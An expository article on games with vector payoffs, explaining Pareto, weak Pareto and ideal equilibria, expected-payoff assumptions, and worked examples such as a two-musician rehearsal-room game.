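# Pareto equilibrium and ideal equilibrium in games with several payoffs per outcome

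## Games whose outcomes have several payoffs

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several parties, called players, each make a choice and the result for each player depends on what all of them chose. In the textbook version, each player receives one number, the payoff, and wants it to be as large as possible. In a multicriteria game, at least one player instead receives a vector payoff, which is a list of numbers with one entry per criterion. For example, a shipping line may care about profit and punctuality, and an army about its losses and the time it needs to advance. Multicriteria games are also called multi-objective games or games with vector payoffs.

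A solution concept is a rule that picks out the combinations of strategies that are stable in some precise sense. For ordinary games the standard one is the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. With several criteria, a change may bring more of one thing and less of another, so it is not always clear whether a player has gained. Pareto equilibrium and ideal equilibrium are the two main classical replacements. In a Pareto equilibrium, no player can do better on one criterion by changing strategy alone without doing worse on another. In an ideal equilibrium, no player can do better on any criterion by changing strategy alone. This condition is strict, and many games have no ideal equilibrium.

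### Best replies and Nash equilibrium

A finite game has finitely many players, a finite list of actions for each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. The players choose without seeing each other's choices. A player may also leave the choice to chance. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the player's actions, and playing one action for certain (a pure strategy) is a special case of it. If the players randomise independently, and $x_j(a_j)$ is the probability that player $j$ takes action $a_j$, then player $i$ expects

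$$u_i(x)=\sum_{a}\Big(\prod_{j} x_j(a_j)\Big)\,u_i(a),$$

where the sum runs over all combinations of actions $a$. A best reply to the other players' strategies is a strategy that gives the highest expected payoff a player can get against them. A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile (one strategy per player) in which every strategy is a best reply to the rest.

Suppose two neighbouring cafés each decide whether to open on Sundays. A café that stays closed earns 0, a café that opens alone earns 3, and if both open, each loses 1. Opening is the best reply to a closed rival and staying closed is the best reply to an open one, so there are two equilibria in which exactly one café opens. A third uses mixed strategies. If the rival opens with probability $p$, opening earns $3(1-p)-p = 3-4p$ on average, while staying closed earns 0. These are equal at $p=3/4$, so every strategy is then a best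 reply, including opening with probability 3/4. If both cafés do this, they are in equilibrium, which requires only that neither can gain by changing alone. Each expects to earn 0, even though together they would earn 3 if exactly one opened.

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every finite game has at least one such profile. He matched each profile with the set of best replies to it. He then checked that this set is convex (any mixture of two best replies is again a best reply) and that a limit of best replies is a best reply to the limit of the profiles. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then yields a profile that belongs to its own set of best replies. The proof relies on the idea of a "highest expected payoff", which is clear when payoffs are numbers but has not yet been defined for lists of numbers.

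### Why a player may keep the payoffs apart

The obvious fix is to turn each list of payoffs into a single number. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) illustrates what this would require with a commuting game. Two people make the same trip, each by taxi or train. The taxi costs 20 and takes 10 units of time, while the train costs 5 and takes 30. If both choose the taxi, they split the fare and pay 10 each.

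Suppose a commuter would pay $w$ units of money to save one unit of time. A taxi alone costs 15 more than the train and saves 20 units of time, so it is worth taking only if $w$ is above 0.75. A shared taxi saves the same time but costs only 5 more than the train, which lowers the threshold to 0.25. A commuter with $w=0.5$ therefore prefers the taxi if the other person takes it and the train otherwise, while one with $w=0.1$ takes the train regardless. The type of game the two are playing thus depends on $w$, and without it we know only that the taxi is faster and the train is cheaper.

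Players sometimes lack an exchange rate between their payoffs because nobody knows the rate in time. Rădulescu and colleagues mention goods for sale on an open market, whose prices can move before a long planning computation finishes. Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, describe traffic-signal controllers at two neighbouring junctions, each balancing the number of vehicles it lets through against fairness between its queues. The right balance differs between peak and off-peak hours, so the designers may not know how to weight the two goals when they train the controllers. Vehicles leaving one junction also join the queues at the other, so whether a controller can let more vehicles through without reducing fairness depends on its neighbour's signal plan.

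In other cases it is doubtful that any rate exists. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020) describes a choice between a treatment that gives 20 more years at 70 percent quality of life and one that gives 15 more years at 90 percent. Some health economists would multiply years by quality and choose the first, by 14 to 13.5, but this doesn't help a patient who sees no reason to multiply. Philosophers call such options incommensurable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the choice between studying law and studying philosophy as an example.

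Being unable to compare the two treatments is different from being indifferent between them. An indifferent person would take whichever came with an extra month of life, but someone who cannot compare them may still be unable to choose after the month is added. Standard utility theory rules this out with its completeness axiom, which requires that for any two options a person either prefers one or finds them equally good. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a parallel theory without this axiom, which he called "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, both as a norm and as a description.

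A player can also be an organisation, as in *Games with vector-valued payoffs and their application to competition between organizations*, and one way to view such a player is as a bargaining game among its internal factions. Firms can have a milder conflict between goals. *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences* (2005) covers firms that want both profits and sales and may be unable to rank two results when one has higher profit and the other has higher sales.

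### The combat problem behind Shapley's paper

The equilibrium theory of these games came out of a military study that got stuck on the exchange rate between delay and losses. Fred D. Rigby describes the study in a historical note to Shapley and Rigby (1959), *Equilibrium points in games with vector payoffs*. His operations research group had to analyse a combat situation in which one side moved forces and the other tried to hinder the movement. Each side's options were clear enough to write down as pure strategies, but every pair of strategies produced two results, a delay and a number of losses to the moving force. The hindering side suffered no losses that would balance them.

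Rigby was sure that an exchange rate between delay and losses had to exist, because both would affect a later battle in the area the force was moving towards. But his group's attempts to estimate it "failed completely". The study could not wait for a better theory, so the analysts assumed several fairly arbitrary weightings and solved the ordinary game that each produced, which Rigby called "a rather unsatisfactory expedient". The problem reached Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California.

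In *Equilibrium Points in Games with Vector Payoffs*, a RAND paper of 13 November, Shapley (1956) studied two-player games whose payoffs have several entries, standing for things like ships, men and money, of unknown relative value. One player wants every entry to rise and the other wants every entry to fall. Neither has any prior opinion about which entries matter more. The theory does not depend on why they have no opinion, so it applies both to Rigby's general, who has a rate but cannot find it, and to the patient who may have none.

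The journal version appeared in the *Naval Research Logistics Quarterly* in March 1959 with Rigby's note attached, so catalogues list two authors and many later papers cite "Shapley and Rigby" for Shapley's theorem. The statistician David Blackwell had also published a theory of vector payoffs in 1956, for games that the players repeat many times. As *Distribution-Valued Games* (2021) points out, Shapley defined the equilibrium without the word "Pareto", which came later.

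### Three ways to compare two vectors

Let $u=(u_1,\dots,u_K)$ and $v=(v_1,\dots,v_K)$ be two payoff vectors with $K$ criteria, where larger entries are better.

- $u$ **strictly dominates** $v$ if $u_k>v_k$ for every criterion $k$.
- $u$ **Pareto dominates** $v$ if $u_k\ge v_k$ for every $k$, and $u_k>v_k$ for at least one.
- $u$ is **at least as good as $v$ on every criterion** if $u_k\ge v_k$ for every $k$.

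Strict dominance implies Pareto dominance, and Pareto dominance implies being at least as good on every criterion. Neither implication runs backwards:

| $u$ | $v$ | $u$ strictly dominates $v$ | $u$ Pareto dominates $v$ | $u$ at least as good on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | (0,0) | yes | yes | yes |
| (1,1) | (1,0) | no | yes | yes |
| (1,0) | (1,0) | no | no | yes |
| (1,0) | (0,1) | no | no | no |

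Neither of the vectors (1,0) and (0,1) dominates the other in any of the three senses, so they are called incomparable. This cannot happen with one criterion, where strict and Pareto dominance both reduce to "greater than" and one of any two different numbers is larger. Incomparability becomes the normal case as the number of criteria grows. If each of $K$ criteria is equally likely to favour either vector, independently of the others, one vector dominates the other with probability $2^{1-K}$, which is a half for two criteria and one in sixteen for five.

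The patient's predicament also arises with these numbers. The vector (1.5,0) Pareto dominates (1,0), but both are incomparable with (0,1). So "incomparable" can't mean "equally good", because then (1.5,0) would be better than (0,1).

Which of these relations a player uses determines when the player will change strategy. A player who switches only when the new payoff vector strictly dominates the old one will switch less often than a player who switches for any Pareto improvement, so strict dominance leaves more profiles stable. Shapley used only these two relations, the extremes compatible with his assumptions, and left aside the many cases between them. Ideal equilibrium uses the relation "at least as good on every criterion", since the chosen strategy must match or beat every alternative on each criterion separately.

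A player with a partial opinion falls between Shapley's assumption and a full exchange rate. Suppose she is sure only that a unit of criterion 1 is worth at least as much as a unit of criterion 2. Then $(1,0)$ is no worse for her than $(0,1)$, although the reverse may not hold. Asadollahi, Hawkins and Hale (2026), in *Online Scalarization in Vector-Valued Games*, describe such preferences with a set $C$ of changes that the player regards as no loss. The set is a closed convex cone, meaning roughly that it contains every sum and every positive multiple of its members. Vector $b$ is no worse than $a$ if $b-a$ lies in $C$, and strictly better if $b-a$ lies in the interior of $C$. If $C$ holds just the vectors without negative entries, these relations become "at least as good on every criterion" and strict dominance. The player in the example also puts $(1,-1)$ into $C$, and adding such changes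 can only make more pairs comparable.

### The rehearsal-room game

Two musicians share a rehearsal room. Each books either the morning (action A) or the evening (action B) without knowing what the other booked. Both play better in the morning, and both prefer to have the room alone, which happens only if they book different times. Each musician's payoff therefore has two entries. The entry for freshness is 1 for a morning booking and 0 for an evening one. The entry for quiet is 1 if the musician has the room alone and 0 if they share it.

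| | Column player: A (morning) | Column player: B (evening) |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player: A (morning)** | (1,0) ; (1,0) | (1,1) ; (0,1) |
| **Row player: B (evening)** | (0,1) ; (1,1) | (0,0) ; (0,0) |

Each cell gives the row player's payoff vector before the semicolon and the column player's after it. The game is symmetric, and either player gets (1,0) for playing A against A, (0,1) for B against A, (1,1) for A against B, and (0,0) for B against B.

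A musician's freshness depends only on her own booking, while her quiet depends on both bookings. If the other musician comes in the evening, the morning gives her (1,1) and the evening (0,0), so the morning is better on both payoffs. If the other comes in the morning, she must choose between (1,0), where she is fresh but the room is crowded, and (0,1), where she is tired but the room is empty. Neither musician has a rate for trading freshness against quiet, and either may choose her booking at random, with any odds she likes.

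## The expected payoff vector and what it assumes

When the two musicians book at random, each of them faces a lottery over payoff vectors. The classical theory replaces this lottery with its average, worked out separately for each criterion. If $u_i(a)$ is player $i$'s payoff vector at the combination of actions $a$, her expected payoff vector under the mixed profile $x$ is

$$u_i(x)=\sum_{a}\Big(\prod_{j} x_j(a_j)\Big)\,u_i(a).$$

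This is the expected payoff formula for ordinary games, except that each outcome's payoff is a list of numbers instead of a single number, so entry $k$ of the result is the player's expected payoff on criterion $k$.

Suppose the other musician books the morning (A) with probability $q$. Then booking the morning yields $q(1,0)+(1-q)(1,1)=(1,\,1-q)$, and booking the evening (B) yields $q(0,1)+(1-q)(0,0)=(0,\,q)$. A musician who books the morning with probability $p$ expects

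$$p\,(1,\,1-q)+(1-p)\,(0,\,q)=(p,\;p+q-2pq).$$

At $q=3/4$, for example, the morning is worth $(1,1/4)$, the evening $(0,3/4)$, and a fair coin toss between them $(1/2,1/2)$.

### The attainable set

Hold the other players' strategies fixed and let one player run through all of her mixed strategies. The expected payoff vectors she can reach in this way form her attainable set. To find its shape, group the terms of the sum by her own action:

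$$u_i(x)=\sum_{a_i} x_i(a_i)\,u_i(a_i,x_{-i}),$$

where $x_{-i}$ stands for the strategies of everyone else. The weights $x_i(a_i)$ are non-negative and add up to 1, and she may choose any weights of that kind. The attainable set is therefore the convex hull of the vectors of her pure actions, meaning the set of all their weighted averages. In a finite game there are finitely many such vectors, so the set is a polytope: a line segment, a polygon or a higher-dimensional solid with flat faces. Each corner is the vector of some pure action, though a pure action's vector can also lie on a face or in the interior.

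For the musician, the polytope is the segment from $(0,q)$ to $(1,1-q)$. When $q$ is below 1/2, the segment slopes upwards, so booking more mornings brings her more freshness and more quiet. When $q$ is above 1/2, it slopes downwards, and she gains freshness but loses quiet. Whether she faces a trade-off therefore depends on what the other musician does. With infinitely many actions, the set of expected payoff vectors can have a curved boundary, like a ball, which complicates the proof that every Pareto equilibrium can be found using weighted sums.

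### The equivalence that Shapley assumed

A musician who tosses a fair coin gets the expected vector $(1/2,1/2)$ whatever the other musician does, because $p+q-2pq$ equals 1/2 for every $q$ when $p=1/2$. But her possible outcomes depend on the other musician. If the other always comes in the evening, the coin gives her either $(1,1)$ or $(0,0)$. If the other always comes in the morning, it gives her either $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$. If she wants to record a difficult piece and must be both rested and undisturbed, she has an even chance when the other comes in the evening and no chance when the other comes in the morning. If either advantage is enough for her, she still has an even chance when the other comes in the evening, but she is sure to get one when the other comes in the morning.

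In the definitions of his 1956 paper, Shapley assumed that players respond linearly to probability mixtures of vectors, so that a lottery giving vector $a_j$ with probability $p_j$ is "entirely equivalent" to receiving $\sum_j p_j a_j$ for certain. He did not argue for this assumption, but referred the reader to the "mixture" axioms that Melvin Hausner, and I. N. Herstein and John Milnor jointly, had published a few years earlier.

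Those axioms concern an operation that combines $x$ and $y$ with weight $\lambda$ on $x$, written $x\lambda y$. Mongin (2001), in *A note on mixture sets in decision theory*, gives Herstein and Milnor's three:

- $x1y=x$;
- $x\lambda y=y(1-\lambda)x$;
- $(x\lambda y)\mu y=x(\lambda\mu)y$.

Lotteries obey all three axioms. The last one means that a half chance of a half chance of $x$ is a quarter chance of $x$. Some odd systems also obey all three. Mongin constructs one with three elements, in which any mixture giving positive weight to both $x$ and $y$ equals $y$, any such mixture of $y$ and $z$ equals $z$, and any such mixture of $z$ and $x$ equals $x$. Hausner's longer list of axioms excludes such cases, and he proved that any system obeying it fits inside a vector space where mixing is ordinary weighted averaging.

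This still does not establish Shapley's equivalence. Lotteries over payoff vectors satisfy Hausner's axioms before anyone takes a mean, because mixing two lotteries averages their probabilities. The musician has four possible outcomes, so her lotteries form a tetrahedron with one outcome at each corner, while her mean vectors fill only a square. Taking the mean loses a dimension, and the coin toss against an evening rival differs from the coin toss against a morning rival only in that dimension. No axiom about mixing makes the two tosses equivalent, so treating them as equivalent requires an assumption about what the player wants.

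### Each criterion as a utility

A later theory makes that assumption explicit. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded expected utility theory, had remarked in 1944 that dropping the completeness axiom would lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", and they did not pursue it. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) worked the idea out in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. They represent a player's preferences by a set $U$ of utility functions instead of one. Lottery $p$ is at least as good as lottery $r$ exactly when

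$$\mathbb{E}_p[v]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_r[v]\quad\text{for every } v \text{ in } U.$$

When the functions in $U$ rank two lotteries differently, the player cannot compare them. Preferences over lotteries on a compact set of prizes have such a representation if and only if they satisfy a continuity condition and the independence axiom. Independence requires that if $p$ is at least as good as $r$, this remains true after mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

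Now let the prizes be payoff vectors and let $U$ consist of $K$ functions, the $k$th of which returns the $k$th entry. Lottery $p$ is then at least as good as $r$ exactly when its mean vector is at least as good on every criterion. A lottery and its own mean have the same expected value under all $K$ functions, so the player is indifferent between them. Shapley assumes this indifference, which amounts to treating each criterion as a utility in its own right. The player must be neutral towards risk on every criterion and must not care whether good results on different criteria occur together.

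The same paper's uniqueness theorem identifies the functions that one could add to $U$ without changing any preference. In these games, they are the weighted sums of the criteria with non-negative weights, plus constants. The theory therefore involves weighted sums as soon as it compares lotteries by their mean vectors, before anyone has chosen weights.

In 1962 Aumann had instead used a single utility function, which gives a higher number to whatever the person prefers but also ranks pairs that the person cannot compare. With finitely many criteria, any weighted sum with strictly positive weights is such a function. Maximising it leads to a choice that no available option beats, but, as Dubra and colleagues point out, one cannot recover the original preferences from it. Aumann corrected one of his theorems in 1964, but it still holds when finitely many linear functions define the preference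 order, as they do in a game with finitely many criteria.

### Average utility and utility of the average

Suppose player $i$ does have a utility function $f_i$ that turns a payoff vector into one number, whether or not anyone else knows it. She can apply it to a lottery in two ways. Average utility, or ESR (for "expected scalarised returns"), values each outcome first and then takes the expectation:

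$$\mathrm{ESR}_i(x)=\sum_{a}\Big(\prod_{j} x_j(a_j)\Big)\,f_i\big(u_i(a)\big).$$

Utility of the average, or SER (for "scalarised expected returns"), takes the expected payoff vector first and then values it:

$$\mathrm{SER}_i(x)=f_i\Big(\sum_{a}\Big(\prod_{j} x_j(a_j)\Big)\,u_i(a)\Big).$$

SER and ESR are equal when $f_i$ is a weighted sum of the payoffs, because expectation is linear. Otherwise they can differ. If $f_i$ is concave, player $i$ values a balanced average at least as highly as a gamble between extremes, so SER is at least as high as ESR. If $f_i$ is convex, the inequality is reversed.

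Ropke, Roijers and colleagues (2022) observe in *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games with Vectorial Payoffs* that an analyst who compares expected payoff vectors without specifying a utility function has already chosen scalarised expected returns (SER), because the player will apply any utility function to an average. Pareto equilibrium relies on the same assumption.

Taking expected values does no harm when the entries are already utilities. If the player is a coalition and each entry is one member's utility, the expected entry is by definition that member's value for the lottery. Baucells and Shapley (2008), in *Multiperson utility*, later studied coalitions with incomplete preferences under risk. Taking expected values is harder to defend in Shapley's own examples of ships, men and money, which are quantities rather than utilities. A commander may well prefer losing 100 men for certain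 to an even chance of losing 200 or none. He could rescale losses so that their expected value reflects his attitude to risk. But rescaling works on one criterion at a time, so no rescaling of freshness and quiet will describe a musician who needs both at once.

A player can also end up with the average payoff itself. *A Utility-Based Analysis of Equilibria in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2020) recommends SER when the players meet many times and their average payoff determines their utility, and ESR when a single play matters. Repeated play alone doesn't make SER appropriate. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a power plant that pollutes every day. SER is appropriate if the city caps emissions over the year, because clean days make up for dirty ones. If the city instead fines the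 plant for each day above a limit, clean days don't make up for dirty ones, and the plant should use ESR.

Repetition gives a player good reason to treat a lottery as its mean, but much less reason to value mean vectors by a weighted sum. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, find independence plausible as a norm when mixing means chance, but add that few people satisfy it for proportions of coffee, milk and sugar. A player who receives the average of many plays is like the coffee drinker, because her mixed strategy blends actual quantities. With utility functions other than weighted sums, a game under SER may have no Nash equilibrium.

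### A case where the average misleads

A baker's recipe takes equal weights of flour and sugar. Each day he can order 4 kilos of flour, 4 kilos of sugar, or 1.5 kilos of each, so his three actions have payoff vectors $(4,0)$, $(0,4)$ and $(1.5,1.5)$. The scarcer ingredient limits what he can bake, so his utility is the smaller entry, $f(u_1,u_2)=\min(u_1,u_2)$.

If he has to bake today, the split order gives him 1.5 and each of the others gives him 0. Tossing a coin between flour and sugar also gives him 0, because he will lack one of them either way. But the coin toss has the mean vector $(2,2)$, which strictly dominates $(1.5,1.5)$, so an analyst who compares expected payoff vectors will discard the only order that lets him bake. An analyst who uses weighted sums will discard it too, because for any weights that sum to 1, the better of the flour and sugar orders scores at least 2 and the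 split order scores 1.5.

The ranking reverses if the ingredients keep and he cares about his average stock over a long period. The utility of the average is then 2 for the coin and 1.5 for the split order. If he tosses the coin each day, the expected value of the smaller average is 1 after two days and 1.25 after four, and it first exceeds 1.5 on the tenth day. He could reach $(2,2)$ in two days by alternating, but in a game, opponents might easily exploit a regular pattern.

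Ismaili (2018), in *On Existence, Mixtures, Computation and Efficiency in Multi-objective Games*, calls it an inconsistency that, under the classical definition, a pure equilibrium can stop being an equilibrium when players can use mixed strategies. Suppose a player's actions are worth $(1,4)$, $(2,2)$ and $(4,1)$. No pure action dominates another, so all three are stable. But if the player can randomise, a coin toss between the first and third actions has expected payoff $(2.5,2.5)$, which dominates $(2,2)$. Ismaili proposes letting a player mix any actions that no other pure action Pareto dominates, given what the others do. This keeps every equilibrium of the classical definition and makes the second action stable again. However, if a player cares only about average payoffs, the classical definition is right to exclude the second action, since $(2.5,2.5)$ is better for her than $(2,2)$.

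For a player who cares about a single play, the remedy goes only part of the way. It no longer averages over her own randomising, but it still averages over her opponents'. The two lotteries that Hayes and colleagues use to separate ESR from SER can arise in just this manner:

| Rival's action | Probability | Payoff from action 1 | Payoff from action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.5 | (4,3) | (1,3) |
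| M | 0.4 | (2,3) | (1,3) |
| R | 0.1 | (2,3) | (10,2) |

Action 1 has the mean vector $(3,3)$ and action 2 has $(1.9,2.9)$, so action 1 is better on both criteria and even Ismaili's definition rules out action 2. But a player with utility $u_1^2+u_2^2$, which rises with each entry as long as payoffs are positive, would take action 2 in a single play because she likes the small chance of a 10. Her average utility is 19 for action 1 and 19.4 for action 2, although the utility of the mean vector is 18 for action 1 and 12.02 for action 2.

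### Comparing whole distributions

An analyst who doesn't know the player's utility function can avoid this by comparing lotteries without averaging them. Hayes and colleagues start from first-order stochastic dominance. Lottery $X$ dominates lottery $Y$ if, for every threshold $z$, $X$ is at least as likely as $Y$ to exceed $z$. When payoffs are vectors, exceeding $z$ means exceeding it on every criterion. Neither the baker's split order nor the coin toss dominates the other. The split order is certain to bring him some of both ingredients, which the coin toss never does, but the coin toss has an even chance of bringing more than 2 kilos of flour, which the split order never does.

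With several criteria, the test can still rank options wrongly for some players. Under this test, the musician's coin toss against an evening rival, which gives $(1,1)$ or $(0,0)$, dominates her coin toss against a morning rival, which gives $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$. But the musician who would settle for either advantage prefers the toss against the morning rival, which always gives her one. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) adds a condition on the distribution of each criterion taken alone. An option that dominates under this stricter test is guaranteed a strictly higher expected utility for a large class of utility functions, though not for all.

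Some ways of ranking distributions can also leave a game without an equilibrium. *Distribution-Valued Games* examines an extremely cautious order on losses, which prefers whichever distribution puts less probability on the worst outcomes, however small the difference. Some games with this order have no equilibrium even in mixed strategies. When each payoff distribution has finitely many possible losses, almost all of them have an equilibrium only if they have one in pure strategies. The problem comes from this particular order rather than from considering whole distributions. If every player instead maximises average utility, which also depends on the whole distribution, the game has one number per player at each outcome and Nash's theorem applies.

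## Pareto equilibrium and weak Pareto equilibrium

Nash's definition extends to vector payoffs if we require that no player can change only her own strategy and reach a payoff vector that dominates her current one. The two kinds of dominance give two kinds of equilibrium. Consider a game with any number of players, in which each player $i$ has her own number $K_i$ of criteria, and let $u_i(x)$ be her expected payoff vector at the mixed profile $x$.

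- $x$ is a **Pareto equilibrium** if no player $i$ has a mixed strategy $y_i$ such that $u_i(y_i,x_{-i})$ Pareto dominates $u_i(x)$.
- $x$ is a **weak Pareto equilibrium** if no player $i$ has a mixed strategy $y_i$ such that $u_i(y_i,x_{-i})$ strictly dominates $u_i(x)$.

At a Pareto equilibrium, no point in a player's attainable set dominates her payoff vector. A strategy that reaches such an undominated point is an admissible reply, or a weakly admissible reply if the test uses strict dominance. Acosta-Ortega and Rafels, in *Security Strategies and Equilibria in Multiobjective Matrix Games*, keep the old name "best reply", as many papers do, although a player may have many such replies and be unable to say which is best.

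Each player compares only her own payoff vectors, so the players need not have the same number of criteria. Shapley remarked at the end of his paper that the two players' payoffs need not be vectors in the same space. Zhao (1991) wrote out the general model for $n$ players in *The Equilibria of a Multiple Objective Game*.

If every player has one criterion, both kinds of dominance mean a larger payoff, and both definitions reduce to Nash equilibrium. With more criteria, every Pareto equilibrium is also a weak one, because a deviation that improves every entry of a player's payoff vector is also a Pareto improvement. Every finite game has at least one Pareto equilibrium, as Shapley showed using weighted sums of the criteria.

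The names of these equilibria vary. Shapley called them "strong" and "weak" equilibrium points, but in ordinary game theory a "strong equilibrium" is something else, an equilibrium that no group of players can improve on by deviating together. Van Megen, Borm and Tijs (1995), in *A perfectness concept for multicriteria games*, credit Shapley with the first study of "Pareto equilibria". Ismaili writes "Pareto-Nash equilibrium", and Deepan, Kumam and Chaipunya (2026), in *Stability of ideal Nash equilibrium points in generalized multi-criteria games*, write "efficient" and "weakly efficient Nash equilibrium". Some papers use a plain name for one version. For example, Borm, Vermeulen and Voorneveld (1998), in *The Structure of the Set of Equilibria for Two Person Multicriteria Games*, call the weak kind just "equilibrium".

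### Mixtures of admissible replies

In an ordinary game, any mixture of two best replies is again a best reply. This fails with several criteria, as a game from Borm and colleagues shows. Player one chooses T, M or B and player two chooses L, C or R. Player one gets (1,1) at T against L, (4,0) at M against C, (0,4) at B against R, and (0,0) everywhere else. If player two plays L with probability 3/5 and C and R with probability 1/5 each, player one's expected payoff is (0.6,0.6) from T, (0.8,0) from M and (0,0.8) from B. All three are admissible, but a coin toss between M and B gives only (0.4,0.4), which is worse than T on both criteria. So the step in Nash's proof that needs a convex set of best replies does not carry over directly.

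### The rehearsal-room game solved

The musicians have only two actions each, which makes their game easier. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which the row and column players book the morning (A). If the row player switches from the evening (B) to the morning, her vector changes by

$$(1,\,1-q)-(0,\,q)=(1,\,1-2q).$$

Any other change of strategy is a positive or negative multiple of this one, so the signs of the two entries determine which replies are admissible.

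| Column player's probability of A | Effect on the row player of moving towards A | Admissible $p$ | Weakly admissible $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q<1/2$ | more freshness, more quiet | only $p=1$ | only $p=1$ |
| $q=1/2$ | more freshness, same quiet | only $p=1$ | every $p$ |
| $q>1/2$ | more freshness, less quiet | every $p$ | every $p$ |

The game is symmetric, so the same table holds for the column player with $p$ and $q$ exchanged. A profile is therefore a Pareto equilibrium when two conditions hold together: $q>1/2$ or $p=1$, and $p>1/2$ or $q=1$. Three kinds of profile meet both:

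- every profile with $p>1/2$ and $q>1/2$;
- every profile with $p=1$, whatever $q$ is;
- every profile with $q=1$, whatever $p$ is.

At $p=q=3/4$, for instance, each musician expects $(3/4,3/8)$. Coming only in the morning would give $(1,1/4)$ and coming only in the evening would give $(0,3/4)$, and neither dominates $(3/4,3/8)$. At $p=0.9$ and $q=0.3$, the row player expects $(0.9,0.66)$ but would get $(1,0.7)$ by always coming in the morning. Both payoffs are higher, so this profile is neither a Pareto equilibrium nor a weak Pareto equilibrium.

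Of the four pure profiles, only the one in which both musicians come in the evening is not a Pareto equilibrium. In each of the other three, either musician would lose freshness, quiet or both by changing her booking.

For weak Pareto equilibrium, the condition "$>1/2$" becomes "$\ge 1/2$". This adds two line segments to the set, one with $p=1/2$ and $q$ from 1/2 to 1, and the other with $q=1/2$ and $p$ from 1/2 to 1. The endpoints $(p,q)=(1/2,1)$ and $(1,1/2)$, where one musician always comes in the morning, were already Pareto equilibria.

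### Boundaries

Suppose both musicians book the morning with probability $1/2+\varepsilon$. This is a Pareto equilibrium for every positive $\varepsilon$ up to 1/2. At $\varepsilon=0$ it is not one, because each musician then expects $(1/2,1/2)$ and could get $(1,1/2)$ by always booking the morning. So a sequence of Pareto equilibria can converge to a profile that is not one, which means the set of Pareto equilibria is not closed. An analyst who computes an equilibrium by successive approximation may end up with such a profile.

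When $q=0.51$, a musician who books the evening gives up a full unit of freshness for 0.02 units of quiet, which she can justify only if she values quiet at least 50 times as much as freshness. The required ratio grows without limit as $q$ falls to 1/2. At 1/2 the evening brings no extra quiet, so no finite ratio justifies it, which is why the boundary is missing. Zhao's equilibrium requires a cap on such ratios, a condition called proper efficiency. A reply is properly efficient if there is some number $L$ such that any deviation that gains on one criterion loses on another at least 1/$L$ times as much. The cap can differ between replies, and 50 is enough at $q=0.51$. In finite games every admissible reply has such a cap, so Zhao's equilibria are the same as the Pareto equilibria and also leave out the boundary.

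The set of weak Pareto equilibria is closed. Suppose a sequence of them converges to some profile, and one player considers a fixed deviation. At each profile in the sequence, the deviation fails to help her on at least one criterion. She has finitely many criteria, so one of them must recur infinitely often, and since expected payoffs are continuous, the deviation doesn't help on that criterion in the limit either. Borm and colleagues chose the weak definition because the set of Pareto equilibria need not be closed.

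In his note to Shapley's paper, Rigby wrote that the difference between the two concepts "usually" concerns boundaries, with the strong set leaving out boundary points that the weak set includes. The rehearsal-room game fits this description. He added that there are exceptions. One arises if each musician has her own soundproof room, so that quiet is 1 for both of them whatever they do. Moving from evening to morning then always changes a musician's vector by $(1,0)$, so the only Pareto equilibrium is for both to come in the morning. But no deviation can improve quiet, so none improves every criterion, and every profile is a weak Pareto equilibrium, even the one in which both musicians come in the evening, tired, for no benefit.

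*Distribution-Valued Games* uses a common shortcut for players with fewer criteria, padding their payoff vectors with zeroes until all vectors have the same length. This is harmless for Pareto equilibrium, the concept used there. It would be a mistake for weak Pareto equilibrium, where a player has a reason to deviate only if every criterion improves. A padded player's zero entry can never improve, so that player would never have a reason to leave any strategy.

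### Pareto equilibrium and joint Pareto optimality

Pareto equilibrium is easily confused with Pareto optimality. Economists call an outcome Pareto optimal if no other outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody. That comparison is across people, and everybody may change strategy at once. For a Pareto equilibrium, we compare payoffs across each player's own criteria while holding the other players' strategies fixed.

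Even with one criterion per player, where a Pareto equilibrium is just a Nash equilibrium, it need not be Pareto efficient for the players together. The mixed equilibrium of the two cafés is an example, because one of them could open alone and gain without making the other worse off. Shapley found the arguments for a noncooperative solution less compelling when the players' interests are not directly opposed.

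The musicians could also do better by coordinating. If each independently books the morning with probability 0.6, they are at a Pareto equilibrium and each expects $(0.6,0.48)$. Suppose they instead agree on a five-day rota. Each has the morning alone on two days, while the other comes in the evening, and both come in the morning on the fifth day. Each is then fresh on three days out of five and undisturbed on four, for an average payoff of $(0.6,0.8)$.

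Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the gap is as wide as it can be. Two agents each choose a number between $-1$ and $1$, written $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. Each agent's action is a random draw from a normal distribution with that mean and variance 1, and both agents receive the same two expected returns:

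$$R_1=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}\,e^{-(\mu_1-1)^2/4-(\mu_2-1)^2/6},\qquad R_2=\tfrac{\sqrt2}{3}\,e^{-(\mu_1+1)^2/6-(\mu_2+1)^2/3}.$$

If either agent raises its number, $R_1$ goes up and $R_2$ goes down. No agent acting alone can raise one return without lowering the other, so every pair of numbers is a Pareto equilibrium of this game. Yet if both agents move, from $(0,0)$ to $(1/4,-1/4)$, $R_1$ is multiplied by $e^{1/64}$ and $R_2$ by $e^{5/96}$, gains of about 1.6 and 5.3 percent.

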